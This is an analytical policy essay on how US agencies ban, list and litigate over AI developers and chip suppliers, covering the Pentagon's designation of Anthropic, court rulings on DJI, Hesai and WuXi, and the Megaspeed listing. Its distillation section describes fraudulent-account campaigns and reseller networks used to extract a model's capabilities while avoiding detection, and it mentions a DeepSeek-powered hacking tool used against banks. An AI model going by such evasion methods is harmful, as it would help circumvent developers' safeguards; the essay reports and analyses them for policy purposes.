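A government needs less evidence to stop buying a product than to ban it for everyone, because as a buyer it is acting as a customer. In early 2025, Australia's federal government and US states including Texas and New York barred DeepSeek from official devices. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems and barred contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon.

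In 2025, the House Select Committee on China proposed a broader measure that would bar all federal agencies and contractors from buying Chinese AI models, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’*. Such bans do not apply to private customers, but a contractor barred from using a model for government work may find it simpler to drop the model altogether than to keep two sets of software.

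### Banning a service and banning a file

Commerce could treat a hosted AI model much as it treated Kaspersky. It could forbid the developer from serving American accounts, make app stores drop the app and give businesses a few months to switch. Some people would get around the ban with foreign accounts, but most businesses would probably comply. The ban would also stop the service from collecting Americans' data. The House Select Committee on China found that DeepSeek sent such data to China through infrastructure connected to a company the US government had designated a Chinese military company.

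A business that runs an open-weight model on its own computers need not send the developer any data or rely on its continued help, so Commerce has no service to cut off. The Kaspersky ban worked because the software became less useful without its maker's support. A downloaded model works just as well the day after a ban, although newer models will gradually overtake it. An effective ban would have to bind the websites that distribute the model or the people who use it, and the Kaspersky ban did not cover users.

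Opponents could also challenge a download ban issued under Executive Order 13873. The order rests on IEEPA, the emergency law behind most financial sanctions, and IEEPA exempts informational materials. Commerce's ban on Kaspersky excluded the company's training and threat reports that were purely informational or educational. Purchase bans avoid this problem because the government needs no emergency power to refuse to buy a product.

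Whichever law it used, the government would also have to trace renamed copies of the model inside other companies' products.

### What the House committees found

In April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China began investigating American companies' use of Chinese AI models. They named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax as developers of concern (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). In their November report, the committees found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use is hard to track.

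The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, the food-delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also consulted AI developers, security executives and federal agencies. Three companies can explain why a business might choose a Chinese model, but they are too few to show how common the choice is.

The committees found that the United States has no open-weight model that matches Chinese ones on price and performance, and that American firms help supply the data Chinese developers train on. They also warned about dependence on China. State funds and subsidised computing help Chinese developers keep their prices low, but Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

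A Chinese model can still pose risks when it runs on American computers. The committees found that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary tests may miss. A business that keeps its data in the United States might therefore still build on a model that writes insecure code in some situations.

The report groups its recommendations under five aims:

- build an American alternative;
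- find out which models are running, and where;
- share information about threats and strengthen defences;
- impose costs on those who extract American models' capabilities illicitly;
- set lasting rules and work with allies.

None of these aims is a general ban on private use. The committees gave about five pages to threat information and defences, but only about one to penalties for extraction. The attacks they describe in South Korea support that emphasis. According to public reports the committees cite, an attacker breached several of the country's largest banks in late September and early October, using a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A criminal would hardly have obeyed a ban on using the model, but better defences might have stopped the attack.

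The committees also use their comparison with Huawei to argue for acting early. In 2012, a House committee warned about Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese equipment maker, years before Congress had to fund the $5 billion programme to replace their equipment.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In March 2026 the Pentagon used its power to exclude suppliers against Anthropic, an American developer whose model, Claude, had been used by US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic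 agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of what the administration now calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws.

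The Pentagon holds that the government, not a supplier, must decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. It argued that laws and military policy already covered the limits Anthropic wanted, and Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and xAI accepted its terms, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. Officials also doubted that they could rely on Claude in a war. Anthropic can change the model's safeguards and weights in new versions, and one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer told the appeals court of a "very real prospect of new red lines". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that a company may criticise the government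 and decline its business, but that a vendor of critical technology creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. It gave evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before deploying it. It told officials it did not object to the operation its executive had asked about, and offered to help them switch suppliers. Its lawyers argued that the government could simply have stopped buying from it, and that the designation was retaliation for its public views on AI safety.

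Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the two laws have different review procedures (Mayer Brown, 2026). The laws also define a supply-chain risk differently, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | Section 3252 (defence procurement law) | Section 4713 (Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a system |
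| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling in 2026 | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September, by two votes to one |
| Designation | Set aside | In force |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit the definition in Section 3252, which she read as aimed at covert sabotage rather than open disagreement over a contract. She also found that the government had retaliated against protected speech and denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond. Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo, written after Hegseth had announced the designation. The day after the formal decision, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all commercial dealings with the company.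 Lin's ruling still allowed the Pentagon to end its own contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

The D.C. Circuit majority held that Section 4713 does not require a bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the judges as writing that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions, but reasoned that it shapes Claude's behaviour in every new version and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. They considered any failure to give earlier notice harmless because Anthropic later put its case to Hegseth and lost.

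Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering intentionally subversive acts carried out by deception, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. CCIA, which had joined a brief supporting Anthropic, raises a similar concern about other contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

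The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both rulings could be right about the definitions. They are harder to reconcile on the government's motive. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism, while the appeals court found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

A safety agency might want a law as broad as Section 4713, since it covers both domestic and foreign developers and does not require proof of bad intent. But Anthropic regarded its two limits on use as safety measures, while the Pentagon considered them an attempt by a private company to control military decisions. A listing law for AI safety would have to specify who decides what use is safe when a developer and a government disagree.

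On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would take the case. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them, but Lin's ruling bars the agencies it covers from enforcing Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's technology.

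## What evidence a listing needs and how courts test it

Anthropic's lawsuits were largely about whether its conduct met the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. Chinese companies that sue over the Pentagon's Section 1260H list usually argue instead that the Pentagon got its facts wrong or never let them respond. Federal courts ruled in three such cases in August 2026, and those rulings are the best guide to how a judge would treat the listing of an AI developer.

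### How much proof each list requires

Adding a party to a trade list generally requires little proof, but the legal wording differs between lists. The Entity List requires "reasonable cause to believe", based on "specific and articulable facts" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Officials must be able to point to those facts, but they don't have to publish them.

The Pentagon cases use a different test, "substantial evidence", which judges apply when they review a decision an agency has already made. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) wrote for the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, that this means evidence "a reasonable mind might accept as adequate to support a conclusion" and that the threshold "is not high". The court relied partly on an earlier case about OFAC, so judges would probably review financial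 sanctions in much the same way.

| List | Words of the standard | Can the target see the evidence? | Can it answer before listing? | Can it sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notorious Markets List | Markets that "reportedly engage in or facilitate substantial piracy or counterfeiting" | Yes, except confidential filings | Yes, in the rebuttal round | Difficult, since the list has no legal effect |
| Entity List | "Reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" | No | No | Only on narrow grounds |
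| SDN List | Anyone the Treasury has "determined" to meet an order's criteria; in practice, OFAC needs "reason to believe" it | Unclassified parts, after listing | No | Yes |
| Section 1260H list | Companies the Pentagon "determines, based on the most recent information available", to qualify; courts look for "substantial evidence" | Unclassified parts, before listing, under an August 2026 ruling | Yes, under the same ruling | Yes |

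### Weak evidence that courts accepted

The phone maker Xiaomi won the first of these cases in March 2021, under an older version of the Pentagon's list. The Pentagon had relied mainly on Xiaomi's plans to invest in 5G and AI and on an award its founder had received from the Chinese government. A federal judge in Washington suspended the listing, reasoning in part that both technologies were becoming standard in consumer electronics. The Pentagon dropped Xiaomi from the list two months later. An AI developer could cite the case to argue that working on AI does not make a company part of the Chinese military.

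The argument is weaker under Section 1260H, which replaced the older law and covers more companies. In December 2024 Congress widened it again to include companies "affiliated with" the Chinese army or certain government agencies, and defined affiliation as a "close formal or informal association".

The lidar maker Hesai and the drone maker DJI both lost court challenges to their Section 1260H listings in 2025, DJI in September. Lidar sensors use light to map a vehicle's surroundings. The Pentagon offered three pieces of evidence that lidar has military uses, and the judge found only one, an online article, helpful. Together with other material, the article was enough to show that Hesai contributed to China's defence industry, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (2025).

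DJI appealed, and in August 2026 the D.C. Circuit accepted most of the Pentagon's case. One issue was whether DJI knowingly received help from China's military planners. The Pentagon cited a news article reporting that a Chinese planning agency had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers", a status that brings tax breaks and subsidies. DJI's lawyers said the company had never received assistance through this status. The court held that the Pentagon could reasonably infer from the article that DJI had received such assistance.

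DJI also complained that the Pentagon had not listed Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell, which it said had the same status and made products with military uses. The court answered that the Pentagon does not have to investigate every similar company before it lists one. An AI developer would therefore gain little in court by showing that its rivals' models were as dangerous as its own.

The court did side with DJI on one point. The Pentagon's report had a section on how DJI contributes to China's defence industry, but everything except the heading was blacked out in the public version. The lower court had filled the gap with arguments from the government's lawyers and facts from elsewhere in the report. Garcia wrote that judges may uphold a decision only for the reasons the agency itself gave, so the court sent the question back. The lower court can now read the classified section privately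 and decide how much of it, if any, to show DJI or its lawyers. The government can rely on secret evidence, but a judge has to check that it contains the agency's reason.

### How WuXi won

WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that researches and manufactures drugs for other firms, sued three days after the Pentagon listed it in June 2026. On 7 August, James Boasberg, chief judge of the federal district court in Washington, barred the Pentagon from enforcing the listing while the case continued (*WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense*, 2026). He found that the Pentagon had misread its sources on all three of its grounds for the listing.

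| What the Pentagon reported | What its source showed |
|---|---|
| A state-owned aviation company's fund owned 5.32 per cent of WuXi | WuXi shares made up 5.32 per cent of the fund's assets |
| WuXi received official approval for studies in partnership with universities supervised by China's defence-industry agency | Other organisations, mostly global drug companies, applied for the approvals, and WuXi was an outside laboratory |
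| A WuXi subsidiary received approval for a drug study with an army hospital | The Danish company Novo Nordisk applied, and the subsidiary was one of three outside laboratories |

WuXi calculated that the fund had really held about $200,000 of its shares, roughly 0.001 per cent of the company. Boasberg did not need to adopt that figure, because the Pentagon's own sources made the mistake clear. He also noticed that the University of Michigan had applied for approval of a study at a hospital linked to Peking University. By the Pentagon's reasoning, Michigan would have had a closer link to China's defence-industry agency than WuXi did.

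The DJI and WuXi listings both relied on thin public sources and differed mainly in accuracy. The Pentagon described its source on DJI correctly and drew a debatable conclusion, which courts tolerate in national security cases. In WuXi's listing, it reported claims that were not in its sources. Boasberg quoted the judge in the Xiaomi case, who had written that the Pentagon's errors there did "not inspire confidence".

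WuXi also had to show that the listing was causing harm that winning the case later could not repair. About 70 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from American customers. Within weeks of the listing, several had paused or cancelled projects, a supplier had suspended shipments, and law firms were advising clients to find other providers. WuXi could not recover these losses from the government, which is generally immune from such claims. A developer that earned most of its money in China would find it harder to show this kind of harm.

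WuXi's victory may be temporary. The Pentagon removed the company from the list on 10 November "without prejudice to relisting", according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (2026), so the Pentagon could list it again with a more careful report.

### A right to answer first

WuXi had tried to prevent these mistakes. It briefed Pentagon officials in August 2024 and answered their written questions. When it met them again in November 2025, it did not know that the deputy secretary had told Congress in October that WuXi belonged on the list. The published justification was one sentence long, and WuXi saw excerpts of the internal report behind it only after suing. Had it seen the report earlier, it could have pointed out the error about the fund immediately.

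Eleven days after the WuXi ruling, the D.C. Circuit decided that companies have a right to this kind of notice. Judge Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, wrote that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it reply before making a final decision. A chance to reply in writing can be enough. The Pentagon had argued that a warning would give companies time to hide their links to the Chinese government. The court was willing to allow exceptions for specific dangers but found no such danger here, because Hesai was already on the list and knew the Pentagon was watching it.

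The right comes from the Constitution's guarantee of due process, which does not protect a company's reputation alone. Under the "stigma-plus" test, a company must also show that the government has taken away a legal right or that the stigma largely shuts it out of its trade. Hesai passed because listed companies automatically lose the chance to compete for certain government contracts. DJI had lost the same chance, but on appeal it argued only that the listing shut it out of its trade. The court rejected that argument because DJI was still the world's leading drone maker.

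Under this test, if an AI safety list only named dangerous services, a developer would probably have no constitutional right to see the evidence before being listed, even if it lost many customers as a result. It would gain that right if Congress later barred agencies from buying from listed developers, as it did for companies on the Pentagon's list. A government that expects such a ban would be wise to give developers notice and a chance to reply from the start.

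The court ruled for Hesai and told the Pentagon to repeat the process properly, but it left the listing in force in the meantime, citing its own earlier practice in national security cases.

### Alibaba's two disputes

Alibaba sued the Pentagon on 23 June 2026, two weeks after its listing. It argued that the Pentagon's findings "have no basis in fact or law", according to Daily Sabah's *Alibaba sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026). 凤凰网's *阿里巴巴胜诉* (2026) reports that Alibaba also said it had sent the Pentagon written material and received no reply.

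On 26 October a federal judge in California gave Alibaba a partial win by blocking the rule that stops the Pentagon from doing business with companies whose lobbyists also work for Alibaba, according to Dow Jones' *Alibaba Scores U.S. Legal Win in Pentagon Lobbying Ban Challenge* (2026). Influential Washington lobbying firms had begun dropping Chinese clients because of the rule. The judge did not decide whether Alibaba belongs on the list.

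Alibaba is also in a dispute with BIS, which put the company's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, on the Entity List over suspected chip diversion. In November 2026, Alibaba denied the accusation and promised to "seek all legal avenues", according to International Business Times' *US Blacklists Alibaba Subsidiary Over AI Chip Risks* (2026).

Apex would have a much harder case than WuXi. WuXi won under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's export-control decisions from that kind of review. A listed company can still argue that BIS exceeded its legal powers, but the textile maker Changji Esquel, which BIS had listed over forced labour in Xinjiang, tried this and lost at the D.C. Circuit in 2022. Apex could also claim a right to notice, as Hesai did. But American courts generally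 give constitutional rights to foreign companies only if they have property or a substantial presence in the United States, and Apex is a Singaporean company that secures computing capacity in Southeast Asia.

As written, BIS's standard, which requires "specific and articulable facts", is at least as demanding as the Pentagon's, but courts have far less power to enforce it. If BIS made an error like the one about WuXi's shares, the listed company might never find out.

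### The accusations of distillation

No court has tested the American accusations that Chinese developers distilled US models without permission, but the accusations show what kind of evidence a government might have against an AI developer and how much of it outsiders can check.

The most detailed public account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), which reported that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude.

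| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | How Anthropic identified the developer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata and infrastructure clues, with timing that matched its published product plans |

Anthropic wrote that it was publishing the account "to make the evidence available", but it mostly described the evidence. It gave totals, its methods of attribution, the skills each developer was after and an approximate example of a suspicious prompt. It did not publish the request logs, the network addresses or the names behind the user accounts, though it said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities.

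In April the US State Department took up the accusation, naming the same three developers in a cable to American missions around the world. Diplomats were to raise concerns about distillation with foreign governments and "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up", according to Tech Edition's *US escalates AI theft claims against Chinese developers*.

In July, officials made more specific claims. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on 21 July and said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones, Fedasiuk reports. A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer builds into its model's answers. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had built a sophisticated platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model while avoiding detection. In Fedasiuk's account, neither official gave data that outsiders could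 check. To test Bessent's claim, researchers would need to know which watermark the government looked for and how often it appears in models not suspected of distillation. The pattern could also reach a model through AI-written text that its developer collected from the internet.

The Chinese government has responded on the companies' behalf. Its embassy in Washington answered earlier accusations by saying that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property. China's commerce ministry has accused American companies of distilling Chinese models too. If true, this would show that the United States applies its rules unevenly, but it would not refute the charge that the Chinese companies used fake accounts.

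By mid-October, the accusations had not put any open-weight developer on the Entity List, and the November listings concerned chips. The most visible response has come from American developers. In July, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said the company was closing millions of accounts a week that facilitated distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

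### What the evidence can prove

To list a developer for illicit distillation, officials would want to show that the accounts were fraudulent, that the developer controlled them and that it used the answers to train its model. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

Anthropic is well placed to show fraud because it can see how customers use their accounts. It found groups of accounts with identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Tens of thousands of near-identical prompts aimed at one narrow skill are also hard to explain as ordinary use.

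Linking the accounts to a developer is harder, because the traffic came through companies that resell access to American models. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers. A match between the accounts and named employees would be persuasive, but outsiders have only Anthropic's statement that it found one. Anthropic says other companies in some cases saw the same actors on their own platforms. The attribution would be more convincing if those companies published their findings separately.

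The use of the answers in training is the hardest part to prove, because training happens on the developer's own computers. Anthropic's best evidence concerns MiniMax, which it caught before the model MiniMax was training had come out. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours. This strongly suggests that MiniMax was collecting training data, but it doesn't show how much the data improved the finished model.

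Researchers and officials disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese AI developers. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee concluded that "much" of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Chhabra put the American lead at six to nine months and said it could have been a year to 18 months without distillation, which would mean distillation had roughly halved it. Fedasiuk thinks many in Washington overestimate the effect. He credits the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 model mainly to a change in its training method, and regards Moonshot's work on coordinating groups of AI agents as the company's own. He thinks stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not end it.

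Officials could list a developer without settling that disagreement. Fedasiuk argues that the government should punish industrial-scale fraud rather than distillation itself. His approach would also make a listing easier to prove, because officials could use account records as evidence of fraud and would not have to reconstruct how the developer trained its model.

The standards in the table above would probably allow such a listing. BIS could treat large-scale fraud against American companies as contrary to US foreign policy interests, and the account records could supply the specific facts it needs. The Pentagon's list would not be suitable, since Section 1260H covers links to China's military and government rather than distillation. H.R. 8283 would make distillation itself a ground for listing.

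Officials could still lose a case by overstating what they know, as the Pentagon did with WuXi. The accusation that Moonshot copied Fable to build Kimi K3 carries this risk. Anthropic's February account mentions neither Kimi K3 nor Fable, so the 3.4 million exchanges it reports cannot by themselves show that the accusation is true. A listing memo that cited them as proof would misstate its source. Officials would need separate records of Moonshot's access to Fable.

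### When the main witness is a competitor

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and several offer free models that its customers could use instead of Claude. In its February account, Anthropic also argued that distillation strengthens the case for limiting China's access to chips, and Chhabra repeated the accusation while the company was calling for tighter export controls. A listing would help Anthropic commercially, so it has a reason to publicise evidence that supports one.

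Anthropic's interest in the outcome doesn't make its accusation false. Only the victim has the logs, and the police don't ignore a bank's records of a fraud just because the bank has an interest in the outcome. Anthropic's account is specific enough for an investigator with access to the records to confirm or refute it.

But other companies have records too. Anthropic says the fraudulent traffic also went through third-party cloud platforms, which would have their own logs. Payment companies and the resellers may have other records. Investigators could compare all of these with Anthropic's logs without relying on Anthropic's interpretation. Federal agencies may already have done so in the investigations that the House committees cite. The committees also received classified briefings and added a classified annex to their report, so some of the evidence may not be public.

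Showing the evidence to the accused would be harder. A developer could learn from detailed logs how Anthropic detects fake accounts, and use that to avoid detection next time. The Hesai ruling lets the government withhold classified material, but a company's confidential records are not classified just because they are sensitive. If an agency had to give this kind of notice, it would need a safe way to share the records. American anti-dumping cases, which concern unfairly cheap imports, offer a model. In these cases, officials let the other side's lawyers read confidential business data if they agree not to share it with their clients.

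An accusation that a model is dangerous would be easier to check than an accusation that it was distilled, at least for open-weight models. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards of the originals. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test its safeguards, and the developer can repeat the test and dispute the result without seeing a competitor's logs.

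## How long a listing takes and how targets get round it

Evidence that will hold up in court takes time to gather, and an AI developer can release another model in the meantime. The table shows how many days several American actions took, with a range where only the month is public. It also includes Moonshot's usual interval between major releases for comparison.

| | Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
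| Pentagon's designation of Anthropic | Hegseth's ultimatum, 24 February 2026 | Formal designation, 3 March 2026 | 7 |
| Special 301 review | Call for comments, 11 December 2025 | Report, 30 April 2026 | 140 |
| Moonshot's models | One major release | The next | About 180 |
| Notorious Markets List | Call for comments, 18 August 2025 | List, 3 March 2026 | 197 |
| Kaspersky ban | Preliminary findings, October 2023 | Announcement, 20 June 2024 | 233–263 |
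| Megaspeed's Entity List entry | Site visit, June 2025 | Listing, 23 November 2026 | 511–540 |

Some of these counts start after the government already had reasons to act. The Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove Kaspersky's software from their computers in 2017, and Commerce opened its Megaspeed inquiry in 2024, at least 692 days before the listing. A fixed calendar can also add to the wait. An AI service that launched just after nominations closed for the 2025 Notorious Markets List might not appear until the next edition, about 17 months later if USTR keeps to the same schedule.

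### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a cloud-computing company based in Singapore and a former customer of Nvidia. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Senator Cotton's office (2025) described it as a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company owned by the Chinese government.

The Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion and opened an investigation in 2024, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's site and interviewed its chief executive.

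What happened next is less certain. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that relied on people familiar with the matter. According to the report, Nvidia's general counsel emailed the agents in August 2025 to say that Jeff Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to follow procedure strictly. Some officials still worried that the contact had compromised the investigation. Commerce suspended its work and handed the case to the Justice Department at that department's request. The joint statement confirms that the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation, but doesn't mention the emails or a pause.

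Singapore was also investigating. It asked the United States for help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore's police found no offence but warned the former chief executive and barred her from returning. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the chips had only passed through Singapore, according to ChinaTechNews.

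The case became a political scandal in early November 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had admitted a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. On 13 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained on television that Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List.

BIS filed the listing rule, Federal Register document 2026-23999, ten days later. The licence requirement applied from that day, two days before the rule was officially published, according to 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026). The rule names Megaspeed and six other companies and gives the same reason for listing each, a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny notes that BIS did not specify which chips, if any, had reached forbidden users. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department had announced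 no charges by 1 December.

Pereira's *US Blacklists Megaspeed Over AI Chip Diversion and Security Concerns* reports a disagreement about how much the listing covers. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, pointed out that the listing lacks the usual footnote extending the restrictions to more foreign-made products. A BIS spokesperson replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever the chip was made.

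### Where the 17 months went

Before a listing, the government has to collect evidence, get the agencies to agree and obtain political clearance. In the Megaspeed case, most of the known evidence-gathering came before the 17 months began. By the end of June 2025, investigators had asked for Nvidia's sales records, inspected the site and questioned the chief executive. BIS needs only reasonable cause to believe that a company poses a significant risk, and it claimed nothing more in November 2026. It may therefore have had enough evidence to list Megaspeed in the summer of 2025.

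Secrecy around the criminal investigation can explain only part of the delay, because Megaspeed had known about the inquiry since the site visit. A public listing would still have revealed some of what the government suspected, which prosecutors often prefer to keep from suspects.

The agencies should have agreed quickly, since the End-User Review Committee normally votes within 30 days of a proposal and needs only a majority. Bessent said that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and USTR had all favoured listing Megaspeed "for months" (Rogelberg, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*, 2026). USTR has no seat on the committee, but the other three would be a majority of its five members whenever the Treasury takes part.

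Bessent did not say whether any of them had called for a vote, only that "Commerce has the pen". That may matter more than the vote count, because BIS, part of Commerce, drafts and publishes the rule. A majority that wants a listing therefore still depends on the department that opposes it.

The remaining obstacle was political. According to press reports that Rogelberg cites, Lutnick had argued to senior White House officials that export restrictions would worsen the trade war with China. On 16 November, President Trump said of Lutnick, "He might have delayed it", but defended him. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book". Political delay was clearer in DeepSeek's case, because the committee had already approved that listing when the administration held it back.

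BIS published the Megaspeed rule within about two weeks of the scandal breaking, so drafting the rule cannot have caused the long delay. Senator Pete Ricketts had proposed a bill to force a decision within 30 days. Such a deadline would help if the 30 days could begin without a formal proposal from a department, but officials could still meet it by deciding not to list the company.

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic shows how fast the government can move when none of these steps delays it. The Pentagon already knew the facts from its own contract talks, Hegseth could make the decision himself, and the president supported him. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic seven days after the ultimatum, although the dispute had begun the previous autumn. The haste caused problems. The Pentagon wrote down its reasons only after announcing the decision, and a judge later set aside one of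 the two designations.

Seventeen months is almost three of Moonshot's usual release cycles. Kimi K3 came out 13 months after the visit to Megaspeed's site. Megaspeed supplied computing rather than building models as Moonshot does, but a government that took as long to list a developer would be acting on evidence about a model the developer had since replaced.

The delay over Megaspeed may have done less damage than its length suggests, because Nvidia had stopped selling to the company in June 2025, within about a month of the government's request for records. But Nvidia's list was only company policy and did not make it illegal for others to supply Megaspeed with Nvidia chips.

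### New companies and new names

An Entity List entry restricts only the companies it names, so a target can try to buy through another company. Cotton complained in his letter that chips were reaching China through "a network of shell companies and subsidiaries". Only three of the seven companies in the November rule have "Megaspeed" in their names, so a supplier that searched its customer records for that word would have missed the other four.

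BIS had tried to close this gap with a rule it published on 30 September 2025. The rule extended the restrictions on a listed company to any affiliate in which listed parties owned 50 per cent or more, much as OFAC's 50 percent rule does for asset freezes. Suppliers would have had to check who owned their customers. The restrictions would have applied immediately to any new subsidiary a listed company set up, without another committee vote.

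The affiliates rule was in force for about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for one year on 10 November 2025. Shortly before the suspension ran out, BIS extended it to 10 January 2027, for a total of 14 months. The notice, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), gives no reason for the extension.

Even if it were in force, the rule would cover only companies that a listed company owns, not its parent or the parent's other subsidiaries. The listing of Apex, Alibaba's Singaporean subsidiary, would therefore not extend to the rest of the Alibaba group. A listed company could also cut its stake in a subsidiary to just under half and keep control in other ways, which is why the EU and the UK look at control as well as ownership.

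Changing a name is cheaper than setting up a company, and it works best against watchlists. The pirate site zoro.to reopened twice under new names, and the voice-cloning service Voicify became Jammable. An AI app could do the same, since its users need only a new web address. A listed company cannot escape an export restriction this way because the restriction applies to the legal entity, whatever its name. BIS can also list aliases, as it did with "7Road International" for Megaspeed's companies in Singapore and Thailand. But a supplier that only checks names against the list may still miss a renamed company.

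### Resellers and rented computing

A developer can use an American AI company's models without having an account with the company. Dagher, Xiao and Feldman describe an office in Beijing's Haidian district where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT. Such resellers advertise on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram and take payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. They pass each customer's requests to the American models through accounts registered abroad.

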